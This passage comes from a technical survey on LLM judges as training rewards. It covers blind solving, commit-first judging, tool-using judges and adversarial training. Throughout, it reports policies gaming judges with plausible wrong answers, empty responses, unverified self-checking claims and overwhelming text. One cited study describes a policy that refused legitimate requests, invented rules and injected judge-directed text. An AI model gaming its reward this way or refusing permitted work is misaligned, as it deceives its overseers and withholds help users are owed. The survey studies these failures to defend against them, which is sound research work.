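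A stronger judge may also depend less on the exact wording of the prompt. Simonds and colleagues found GPT-4o much less sensitive to prompt changes than Qwen2.5-7B, and harder to exploit. With GPT-4o as the judge, a policy improved from 50% to 67% on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest on which GPT-4o scores 42%. This resistance to exploitation may not carry over to other tasks. In *Gaming the Judge*, GPT-4o was given an explicit warning and the screenshots, but its false-positive rate was still 18 points higher when the agent's reasoning reported progress that had not happened.

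## What happens when the judge redoes the check itself?

A developer can have the judge work out the answer itself instead of telling it to distrust the response. This reduces the judge's need to rely on claims in the response, by an amount that depends on the procedure. Suppose the policy answers the date question with 74 and says it checked a calendar.

| Procedure | What the judge does | What the response can still influence |
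|---|---|---|
| Recompute instruction | Reads the response, counts the days as instructed, then gives a score | The count and the score |
| Commit-first judging | Writes its own number before using the response, and accepts only a match | The judge's own number, because the response is in the prompt |
| Blind solving | Counts the days without seeing the response, and a program compares the two numbers | Only the number that the program compares |
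| Tools | Runs code, tests or a search, then scores the response | What the judge decides to run, and how it reads the result |

### Self-play against a judge that sees the answer

Zhou compared the first three procedures on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Qwen3-4B was both policy and judge. As the policy, it had to return a final answer and a short trace of its work in a fixed format, with its longer reasoning mode switched off. Zhou restricted it this way to keep accuracy down to about 21%, which leaves room for a large judge–truth gap.

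In each of two rounds, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and the judge accepted or rejected them without a reference answer. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the policy to prefer the accepted ones.

On the 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on average over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou formed the pairs from the answer key instead, the same training raised accuracy by 0.03 and barely changed the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO.

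The policy exploited the judge with plausible wrong answers rather than claims about its answers. After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were tidy and shorter on average than before, but contained arithmetic errors. Zhou's results therefore bear on self-advocacy only indirectly. They show how to make a judge check a calculation before accepting the result, and a judge that skips the arithmetic is unlikely to investigate a claim that someone checked it.

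The judge's ordinary prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently. Zhou also tried a stronger instruction to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain. With this instruction, on a sample of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers, although it solves 93% of these problems when working alone.

### Bigger judges and more of them

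Zhou had other judges score the same policy's answers. None of them had supplied the reward, so the policy had no chance to adapt to them. The table gives the share of wrong answers each accepted:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
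| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run with the mildest effect. Over all three runs, the unanimous panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training.

The panel is barely stricter than Llama alone, because the three judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. If their errors were independent, the panel would have accepted about 47%. Zhou explains the overlap by assuming that every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible, so all the acceptance rates rise together. Changing the voting rule doesn't help, as long as an extra vote for an answer never counts against it.

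Zhou also used the panel as the reward. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%, and accuracy didn't change. In another experiment, Llama alone supplied the reward for the Qwen policy, and the gap after training was still 0.40.

### Committing to an answer first

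Under commit-first judging, Qwen3-4B's false-positive rate on the sample fell to 0.012, or about one mistaken acceptance among roughly 90 wrong answers. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time. A Llama judge that committed first had a false-positive rate of 0.035.

Blind solving did equally well on the full test set. Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before the policy's training and 1.0% after, and accepted 97% of correct answers.

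Zhou concludes that seeing a candidate answer anchors the judge to it unless the judge commits to its own answer first. The judge may also have lacked room to do the calculation. The ordinary prompt limited its reply to three short fields, with the score first, and Zhou capped the output at 256 tokens. If the recompute instruction kept that format, the judge had nowhere to write out a calculation before giving its score. In a later experiment, the judge that saw the answer was again limited to 256 tokens, while the blind solver had 2,048 and its reasoning mode switched on. Some of the improvement may come from doing the calculation at all, and a recompute instruction might work better if the judge had room to follow it.

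Zhou tested commit-first judging on fixed responses and in best-of-N selection, but not as a training reward. In training, a policy might learn to write responses that sway the judge's own answer, since the judge's prompt includes the response. Blind solving prevents this because the judge never reads the response.

Zhou tested blind solving under continued training by repeating the self-play experiment with the blind solver's verdict as the reward. Over two rounds and three runs, the solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts its false-positive rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The ordinary judge's false-positive rate had risen from 65% to 89% on the same questions. The policy's accuracy stayed flat, but even using the answer key as the reward had raised it by only 3 percentage points, so the runs were too short to show how much a policy can learn from the blind solver's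 reward.

A second set of runs used Gemma-3-12B as the policy. When Gemma judged itself in the ordinary way, the judge's pass rate became inflated in three of five runs. Zhou tried Qwen3-4B as a blind solver in three runs, and the false-positive rate stayed near 0.005 in all of them. One of these matched a run in which ordinary judging had caused no inflation, so only the other two test whether the blind solver prevents it.

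Qwen3-4B scored the same answers from two of the inflated runs in two ways. It accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers when it had them in view, but 0.5% and 1.0% when it solved the problems without seeing the answers.

Applied to self-advocacy, blind solving works like a perfect filter, so it neither rewards claims nor discourages them.

### Why an independent judge is hard to fool

The low false-positive rate follows from the acceptance rule. Let *t* be the correct answer to a question, *a* the policy's answer and *S* the judge's own answer. The judge accepts only if *S* = *a*. If the policy is wrong, *a* differs from *t*, so a judge that accepts must have an *S* that differs from *t* too. Every false acceptance therefore requires an error by the judge:

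P(*S* = *a*, given that *a* is wrong) ≤ P(*S* ≠ *t*, given that *a* is wrong).

The left side is the false-positive rate, and the right side is the judge's error rate on the questions that the policy gets wrong. Qwen3-4B fails on 7% of the problems on its own, so Zhou puts the upper bound at 0.07. The measured false-positive rate is lower, at 0.012, because a false positive occurs only when the judge makes the same mistake as the policy. By these figures, that happened in about one in six judge errors.

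The inequality holds for any judge that accepts only answers that exactly match its own. The ceiling is useful when the judge solves the problem without seeing the response, because the response then can't raise the judge's error rate, and a developer can measure that rate in advance. Zhou also uses the ceiling to test for anchoring. A judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers can't be solving the problems independently with a 7% error rate and then comparing answers.

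The ceiling can rise during training, because training changes which questions the policy gets wrong. If a policy learns to reproduce the judge's answer to every question, it is right on 93% of them, and the judge accepts all its answers. That includes the 7% where both are wrong, so the false-positive rate is 1. The inequality still holds, since the judge's error rate on those questions is also 1.

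The judge's overall error rate, here 0.07, still caps both the share of all responses that are wrong but accepted and the judge–truth gap. With an independent judge, the gap is therefore a better metric to track than the false-positive rate, which may rise simply because the policy has become as accurate as the judge.

When the judge redoes the check itself, the policy can inherit the judge's mistakes. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested judges in a search for high-scoring programs. On a task that required merging intervals, an ordinary judge accepted 90 of 96 candidates in one run and 93 of 96 in another, and every accepted candidate failed a hidden set of tests. With commit-first judging, where the judge commits to its own answer first, it accepted none of the 96 in either run. But on a task where the judge's committed answer was wrong, the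 search in one run converged on exactly the judge's score. In another comparison, a smaller judge that could solve the task resisted exploitation better than a frontier model that couldn't.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

Zhou found the same dependence on ability in the best-of-N experiment with 120 programming problems. The table shows the judge–truth gap when each judge chose among 16 programs:

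| Judge | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 0.225 |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its solutions were wrong and it compared the candidates with them. The larger judges still had a sizable gap. Correct programs rarely have the same text, so a judge can't require an exact match. In this test, the judge sketched an algorithm and then decided whether the candidate was correct, so it could still be persuaded. Requiring a complete program instead of a sketch hardly changed the result for the 8B judge (0.231).

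A medical answer or a research summary is even harder to match. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or executable tests in such cases, but didn't try it.

The GSM8K experiments also gave the judge an unusual advantage. The same model was right 93% of the time as a solver and 21% of the time as a policy, mainly because the policy had to answer in a restricted format. A developer who trains a strong policy with its reasoning switched on may have no judge that solves the problems much better than the policy. The evidence for blind solving as a reward comes from small models, short answers and two rounds of training.

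The bound also covers only mistaken acceptances. A blind solver that gets a question wrong rejects every correct answer to it, and Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found that such rejections can generalize. In 814 training runs, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned either to answer factual questions from memory or to abstain. One judge had rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the policy trained on its verdicts refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals. Changing only those twelve verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The loss was not visible in overall accuracy or the abstention rate.

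Yue also tried training without a judge, rewarding the policy for giving the answer that most samples from the untrained model agreed on. In effect, the starting policy served as the blind solver. The trained policy scored as well on the answer key's reward as one trained with the key itself, and it kept answering the questions about capitals.

### Judges that run code

A judge that makes arithmetic mistakes can run a program instead, as the weak judge in OpenAI's word-count experiment could have done. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. A user asks for a letter written in capitals in which O appears at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, working in text alone, counted 23 in one response and 20 in another, and failed both. A judge with a Python interpreter counted 58 and 60, and found that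 only the first response was entirely in capitals.

Access to the interpreter wasn't enough, though. Xu and colleagues therefore trained judges to use it, on about 26,000 examples in which one response was known to be better than another. The judge reasons, writes code, reads the output and may repeat this before giving its verdict. Its reward was

reward = *C* × (0.1 + 0.9 × *V*),

where *C* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and *V* is 1 only if the output has the required format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. A correct verdict with broken code thus earned 0.1, and a wrong verdict earned nothing.

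One version of the judge first learned from about 10,000 demonstrations by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on its own successful attempts. The table shows accuracy on PPE Correctness, a benchmark that pairs correct responses with incorrect ones. The judge either scores the responses separately, as it would in most reinforcement learning, or compares them side by side.

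| Judge (Qwen3-8B) | Scored separately | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 61.1% | 65.5% |
| Code, no training | 56.7% | 65.7% |
| Trained with demonstrations | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| Trained on its own attempts | 70.3% | 75.7% |

Xu and colleagues repeated the training without code execution to isolate the tool's effect. The text-only judge did worse on reasoning and instruction following but slightly better on chat and safety. In the original training, the reward discouraged tool use in those two areas, because the judge earned the format credit on safety and general helpfulness prompts only if it ran no code. The judge with code execution therefore learned to decide open-ended questions, where claims are hardest to check, by reading the responses.

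All of these tests used fixed responses. In best-of-N selection, the judge also beat a text-only judge by 3.9 to 6.7 percentage points on difficult mathematics and programming tasks. Xu and colleagues left training a policy with the judge to future work, and they didn't test the judge on responses with false claims.

Training can also make a judge stop checking. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of competition programs that could write and run its own tests. They first rewarded it only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the judge could do well by rejecting almost every program. Its average tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to below one, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58% while its reward rose.

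The judge then received a reward of only 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program. It received another 0.75 if it produced a valid input on which the program failed, and smaller amounts for intermediate steps and for naming the type of failure. After training with this reward, the judge found such an input for 62.7% of faulty programs, up from 40.6% before. Its accuracy on a benchmark with both correct and faulty programs rose from 71.4% to 87.4%.

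The judge can prove a program wrong by finding an input that makes it fail, but it may miss such an input, so its acceptances are less certain than its rejections. Deng and colleagues tried an extra penalty for accepting faulty programs but left it out of the final version. On the harder part of the benchmark, their figures imply that with the penalty, the judge's false-positive rate fell from about 11% to 7%, while the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 23% to 37%. They used the judge to select and revise programs, not to supply a policy's reward.

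### Verdicts from active judges as the reward

In 2026, several groups trained policies on the verdicts of judges that run or operate something. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for agents that use a computer through its screen. A screenshot may not show whether an agent saved a file, so the system inspects the computer after the agent has finished. A judge lists the conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the probe, then looks for evidence on the unresolved ones, with instructions not to complete or repair the agent's work.

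If a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, one slide without notes is enough to show that the task failed. On such a task, an untrained GPT-5.4 judge requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to choose its checks and decide when to stop. Its verdicts matched the true outcome 74.1% of the time on average across three benchmarks, compared with 68% to 70% for untrained judges ranging from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4.

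They then froze the judge and trained an agent with GRPO on its verdicts. They report that the share of tasks the agent solved in at least one of four attempts rose by 3.21 percentage points overall (nine more of the 280 tasks) and by 5.40 points on held-out tasks involving several applications (four more of the 74). The gain is small, but programs checked the outcomes in the final test, so the agent can't have achieved it by persuading the judge.

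In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) used a browser-operating judge as the reward for building web pages. A planning model reads the page and lists clicks, key presses and other actions, which a program carries out in a live browser. A judge then scores the recording and the source code against a rubric. The team compared this reward with two that relied on static material. The policy raised its score under static judging by writing longer and longer code. With the interactive judge, its output length stayed stable and its test score was higher.

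In this continued-training test, checking behavior reduced exploitation through length. But the interactive judge still receives the source code, where a policy can write comments that praise the page.

When a verifier combines code with a language-model judge, running the code protects only the part of the verdict that the code decides. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, used such a verifier as a training reward. The policy learned to fill some of its actions with complicated text that overwhelmed the language-model judge, and the verifier accepted failed attempts. An additional check on style stopped this in later runs. *Agent World Model* (2026) also uses a language-model judge supported by code to supply a training reward, in artificial environments for tool-using agents.

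### Checking facts by search

For factual answers, the judge can search for evidence, as in the reward described in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). Qwen3-32B extracts the checkable claims from a response, a search retrieves the four most relevant passages for each claim, and the same model decides whether the passages support it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) contrasts this with a stricter reward, which depends on whether the retrieved documents contradict any part of the response.

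The two rewards would probably treat self-advocacy differently. No document will support or contradict "I checked this against current guidelines", so the sentence adds nothing to a reward for supported claims but also goes unpenalized under a reward for avoiding contradictions. The reward for supported claims also includes a language-model judge's rating of the answer's relevance, which empty assurances could still influence.

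### What it takes to repeat a claimed check

A judge can verify an answer without learning whether the policy checked it. A judge that has counted the days itself still needs a log of the policy's tool calls to tell whether the policy consulted a calendar. The training software has to write that log, because a policy could invent its own. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward based on an unfaithful log can credit work that never happened, and that a reward based on a stale cache can credit outdated facts.

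A judge can also compare the agent's account with fresh evidence. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an earlier system, ProRe, that draws one set of claims from the record of an agent's actions and another from its own inspection of the environment, then checks whether they agree.

To repeat a reported check, the judge needs whatever the check used, such as the program, the input data or the search query. It also needs an environment where these behave as they did before, with the same software versions, and enough time to run the check. For a random procedure, it may need the same random numbers. A judge with one minute per response can't repeat a simulation that ran overnight, though it can look for the output file and test a small part of it.

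In some environments, the judge can inspect each attempt only once. In *VeriCUA*, the probe's clicks change the computer's state, and running the agent again may not reproduce the state it left behind. Unsaved edits can differ even when the screenshots look the same.

Other claims don't describe a check the judge can repeat. "I considered the alternatives" describes a process inside the policy, and "nothing is missing" doesn't specify a procedure. The judge can run its own check or withhold credit, but it can't establish whether the policy carried out the check it reported.

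Running a policy's code also gives the policy new ways to interfere with the grading. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents, treats submitted code as potentially hostile, so it runs the code under a user account that can't write the reward and keeps the test cases hidden. For tasks about speed, it generates inputs at grading time and uses different ones for correctness and for speed, so that a program can't save answers from one test and reuse them in the other. The reward is zero if the build fails, some tests don't run or the time runs out, because otherwise a policy could benefit from preventing the check.

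### When the judge runs the policy's own tests

The judge can run the tests a policy wrote for its own code, but the results may prove very little. Suppose the policy writes a program that counts the days between two dates but ignores leap years. It adds three tests, all with dates in 2025, and reports that every test passes. The judge runs them and confirms the report, but the program still miscounts any period that includes February 29, 2028.

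The judge therefore needs tests that come from the task description, not from the response. The Qwen Team saw evaluator agents fail on this point when grading whole software projects, although the agents could inspect and run the code. Some only read the code, and others ran the project's existing tests instead of writing their own. Some repaired the code before grading it, which hid the defects, or excused a failed test by arguing that the program's different behavior was acceptable.

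The team revised the evaluator's instructions several times and measured how often its favorite among up to four versions of a project was also the best according to a hidden test suite. The share rose from 57.9% with the first revision to 67.4% with the fourth. The revision that dealt with borrowed tests, repairs and excuses had no clear effect by itself, since it lowered the share from 63.9% to 62.4% but slightly improved the overall ranking of the projects. A fifth revision with many more rules lowered the share to 59.6%.

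The team used this evaluator to choose examples for fine-tuning, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned on 9,139 examples chosen by the evaluator scored 23.5 on a programming benchmark, while one fine-tuned on the same number of randomly chosen examples scored 21.6.

A policy can also learn to run checks for show. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a reward in which a language model judges whether an agent followed a good working process, such as testing and fixing its code repeatedly. An agent could satisfy this by running the same test over and over. The log would show that the checks took place, although they contributed nothing. The system counters this with programs that detect such repetition and can only subtract reward.

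### What the extra checking costs

Blind solving can take little compute for its accuracy. Since the judge's answer doesn't depend on the response, a developer can compute it once per question, compare it with all 16 responses in a group, and reuse it later in training. But if the answer is wrong, reusing it repeats the error every time the question comes up. Commit-first judging needs a new judgment for every response. For programming problems, Zhou allowed the judge up to 24,576 tokens for its own solution and 12,288 for the judgment.

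Judges that use tools vary widely in how much time and compute they need. Xu and colleagues report that theirs took no longer than the text-only judges they compared it with, partly because they had fine-tuned it on short attempts with few tool calls. The judge of competition programs used far more compute. In one comparison by Deng and colleagues, its median response was 17,200 tokens over ten turns. At that length, judging 16 responses to one problem would take about 275,000 tokens. A constant penalty on length cut the median to 12,900 tokens and seven turns, but it also reduced the share of faulty programs for which the judge found failing inputs from 62.3% to 59.1%.

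The trained judge in *VeriCUA* chose better checks and so used 48% to 60% fewer probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with examples in its prompt. Its verdicts were also more accurate. The Qwen Team reduced the work of checking by having the planner write all its browser actions in advance instead of choosing each one after seeing the last result. As a result, the judge can't follow up on something unexpected, such as an error message that appears only after the third click.

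## Can a judge be trained to resist?

Solving the problem or running code takes compute for every response the judge grades. A developer can instead do most of this work in advance by training the judge on responses that would otherwise fool it. In adversarial augmentation, the developer collects or writes responses that earn credit despite lacking substance, labels them as failures, and fine-tunes the judge on them along with ordinary graded responses. The ordinary responses keep the judge from learning to reject everything.

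For a judge that answers yes or no, fine-tuning minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ ln P(correct label | question, response).

Suppose the judge accepts an empty response with probability 0.9. The correct label, "no", then has a probability of only 0.1, so this example adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the loss. An ordinary wrong answer that the judge accepts with probability 0.05 adds only about 0.05. Fine-tuning therefore changes the judge most on its worst mistakes, but only if the developer has found them and put them in the training data.

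One way to find training examples for a judge is to study where graders go wrong. For *CompassVerifier* (2025), experts checked 5,000 graded samples by hand and recorded the reasons for the errors. The researchers then turned each cluster of errors into a template for new training examples, describing the type of question and mistake. One aim was to make the judge less lenient toward conceptual errors in fluent responses.

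### Master-RM: examples with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with the correct answer. The policy ended up writing responses of fewer than 30 tokens that had no content, and the judge accepted them.

The training data for a judge that rejects such responses started with 160,000 existing examples, each containing a question, the correct answer, a response and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For another 20,000 examples, GPT-4o-mini solved questions drawn from this set step by step, and only the first sentence of each solution was kept. That sentence usually announces what the solution will do and gives no answer, so all 20,000 were labeled "no". This labeling didn't require a judge, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct would have got many of the labels wrong.

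Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data and called the results Master-RM. They tested the models with ten responses that had no content and did not appear in the training data, submitting each as the answer to every question in five test sets. The table also includes a judge from earlier work that started from the same 7B model but learned only from the 160,000 ordinary examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. This measurement used ordinary responses, 2,500 for the comparison with GPT-4o and 500 for the comparison with people.

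| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary examples only | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | – | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.89 | 0.88 |

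Master-RM-7B rejects almost all of the empty responses and grades ordinary ones about as well as GPT-4o does. But most of its improvement over the original 7B model comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which lowered the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, although part of that drop may come from a change in the prompt. The 20,000 added examples lowered the rate further, to 0.1%. Nearly all of this second drop came from one test set of open-domain questions, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four sets, it was already 0.1% or lower.

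The 32B version was slightly easier to fool than the 7B version. Zhao and colleagues did not report a 32B judge trained without the added examples, so it's unclear how much the examples helped at that size.

For some tasks, changing the prompt works nearly as well as training. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the correct answer, its false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to 0 on grade-school math and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder math. Perhaps a judge that sees the question solves it and then compares the correct answer with its own result instead of with the response. On the open-domain questions, where the judge often needs the question to interpret the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

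All of these tests use fixed responses. Zhao and colleagues recommend Master-RM as a judge for reinforcement learning, but their main experiments include no policy trained against it. Repeating the run that collapsed, with Master-RM as the judge, would have shown whether the policy learns to solve problems or finds something else that the judge accepts.

### Would such a judge also discount claims?

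The ten test responses differed from the sentences in the training data, so Master-RM learned more than a list of phrases. But a simple rule, rejecting any response that lacks a final answer, fits all 20,000 added examples. That rule doesn't help with "74. I went through the days again on a calendar," which has a final answer. The judge must still detect that 74 is wrong, despite the claim to have rechecked it.

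Zhao and colleagues note that signs of self-verification may also appear at the end of a response, but leave those to future work. Master-RM therefore does not show that training on empty responses makes a judge resist a response's claims to have checked its own answer. Master-RM also has the correct answer in its prompt, whereas a judge of medical advice, the task where claims do the most damage, has only a rubric.

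A developer could make training examples for claims with fairly little work. Adding "This answer is correct and complete" to a response doesn't change whether the answer is right, so the developer can insert claims into responses that already have reliable labels and keep the labels. For a rubric item that asks for a second method, the developer would label the remark about the calendar "not met" and the month-by-month count "met".

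However, the share of correct answers among responses with claims matters. Suppose 8,000 of the 160,000 ordinary examples contain a claim, and 60% of those 8,000 are correct. If the developer adds 20,000 wrong answers with claims, that share drops to 4,800 ÷ 28,000, or 17%. When a question is too hard for the judge to check, the judge can then lower its loss by treating a claim as a sign of a wrong answer. Training with this judge would penalize honest responses that mention a check. To keep the share at 60%, the developer would also have to add 30,000 correct answers with claims. If responses without claims are also right 60% of the time, a claim is then no evidence of whether an answer is correct, and the judge can lower its loss only by examining the answer.

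### Reasoning judges and a fooled reference judge

A judge that reasons before it scores might resist exploits that aren't in its training data. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training policies against fine-tuned judges for up to 1,200 steps, using no adversarial examples.

The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. Some of the resulting judges gave the score directly. The reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first, which they learned by imitating the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

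reward = 1 − (predicted score − gpt-oss-120b's score)² ÷ 81,

with −1 for an invalid output. This second stage mostly taught them to keep to the format.

Each judge then supplied the reward for three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, while gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha on fixed responses, multiplied by 100:

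| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Same pattern |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Same pattern |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Every policy eventually got close to the maximum score from its own judge. All the policies trained under judges without reasoning ended up exploiting them. Larger judges only delayed this and allowed a higher peak, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

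A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement in the table would have chosen wrongly. That was the 14B judge with rubrics, which policies exploited. Policies trained with the 4B reasoning judge seemed to keep improving, even though its agreement was the lowest.

Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the improvement wasn't real. The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge refused legitimate requests, justified the refusals with invented rules, and then assured the reader that refusing had been right. They describe this strategy as combining needless refusal, prompt injection (text that a judge may mistake for part of its own instructions) and inflated self-assessment. The policy used it consistently in the 100 responses they inspected.

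The strategy fooled both gpt-oss-120b, which had only audited the run, and GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. From the start, the prompt for gpt-oss-120b had contained a rule against adversarial responses. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

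Here self-advocacy was part of a strategy that worked despite fine-tuning, reasoning and explicit warnings, though it's unclear how much it contributed on its own. Comparing the training judge with the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, would have shown almost no gap, because both accepted the same bad responses.

The reasoning judges may have acquired this weakness by imitating gpt-oss-120b. A policy that learns to fool a close imitation will often fool the original too. Consistent with this, the exploits that worked on judges that learned to reason without imitation didn't work on gpt-oss-120b. But exploits also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no such connection to the judges, so imitation can't be the full explanation.

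The result also shows a risk in adversarial augmentation. If a developer used gpt-oss-120b to label the Llama policy's refusals, it would give many of them top scores, and training on those labels would teach the judge to reward them. The labels have to come from people, a program, or the way the developer constructed the examples.

The exploit appeared late, as self-praise did in the CHERRL runs. When policies were trained with the reasoning judges, their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, which suggests that the policies discovered the strategy only around then.

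### Searching for exploits in rounds

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers keep strengthening the judge through adversarial training and other methods. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had already done this for reward models that return a single number without a written verdict. They found the exploits by training an adversary, a separate language model whose reward depends on fooling the target reward model. Each round has four steps:

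1. The adversary trains on prompts, and earns more when the target scores its response highly and a second reward model scores it poorly.
2. A filter keeps the responses that the target rates above the starting policy's average and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. The researchers pair each of these with an ordinary response of above-average score and label the ordinary one as better.
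4. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch.

The adversary's reward is

target's score − *λ* × second model's score,

provided that the target's score exceeds the average for that prompt. Otherwise the adversary gets a much lower reward. Bukharin and colleagues used values of *λ* between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counted for far more than an extra point from the target.

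The adversary was very effective at first. It attacked three leading reward models, and human graders confirmed that these preferred the worse response in 79% to 100% of the sampled pairs, depending on the model. Each model had its own weakness, and attacks on one worked weakly or not at all on the others, so a developer can't assume that examples collected against one judge will protect another.

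After two rounds, the adversary no longer succeeded, and the researchers stopped. Policies then trained against the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary one. In a synthetic version of the experiment, the best score a policy reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that the policy took longer to start exploiting the reward model.

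This is one of the few continued-training tests of adversarial augmentation, and the result is favorable. The two rounds tripled the compute, from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Using well over 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect the examples were too similar, so the reward model overfitted to them.

The search is poorly suited to finding self-advocacy. Suppose "This answer is correct and complete" raises the scores from both reward models by 0.5. With *λ* = 10, adding the sentence changes the adversary's reward by 0.5 − 10 × 0.5, or −4.5. Training would therefore push the adversary to avoid the claim, even though it inflates the target's score. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, the method misses responses that every reward model overrates. To find such claims, a developer would have to replace the second reward model with something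 the claims can't affect, such as an answer key or a blind solver.

### Does retraining on old exploits stop new ones?

If augmentation protects a judge only against the kinds of text in its training data, a policy should switch to other kinds. The runs in which Lyu and colleagues blocked one type of empty response suggested this, but they had planted the alternatives. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested the idea without planting alternatives.

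Their policy wrote replies as a clinical counselor, and the reward model predicted which reply a psychologist would prefer. They had a list of 20 patterns that the reward model appeared to favor in an earlier run, such as packing several questions into one. They built about 15,000 new pairs from that run's responses. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of the patterns and scored in the top quarter, while the rejected reply showed at least one. They then trained a new reward model on these pairs and about 30,000 original examples.

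The new model was about as accurate on the test set as the old one (78.6% and 78.5%), but it didn't stop the exploitation. A policy trained against it first improved and then declined on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health conversations, while its reward kept climbing. Most of the patterns found in this run were not on the first list.

The simplest explanation is that retraining worked against the listed patterns and the policy found others. A repeat run on the original reward model would strengthen the evidence, because two runs might produce different lists by chance. Still, the decline on MindEval shows that 15,000 examples of known exploits weren't enough.

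This is compatible with the result of Bukharin and colleagues, whose policies also eventually stopped improving, but later. In both studies, retraining removed known weaknesses, but a policy trained for long enough could still find the rest.

### Updating the reward while the policy trains

A fixed judge can also become outdated without the policy exploiting any particular weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, cites a judge that works without a reference answer. It rejected 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% once the model writing them was stronger. A developer can respond by updating the reward during the run.

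Baldo and colleagues do this with a method called Dynalize, which leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalized patterns in the response.

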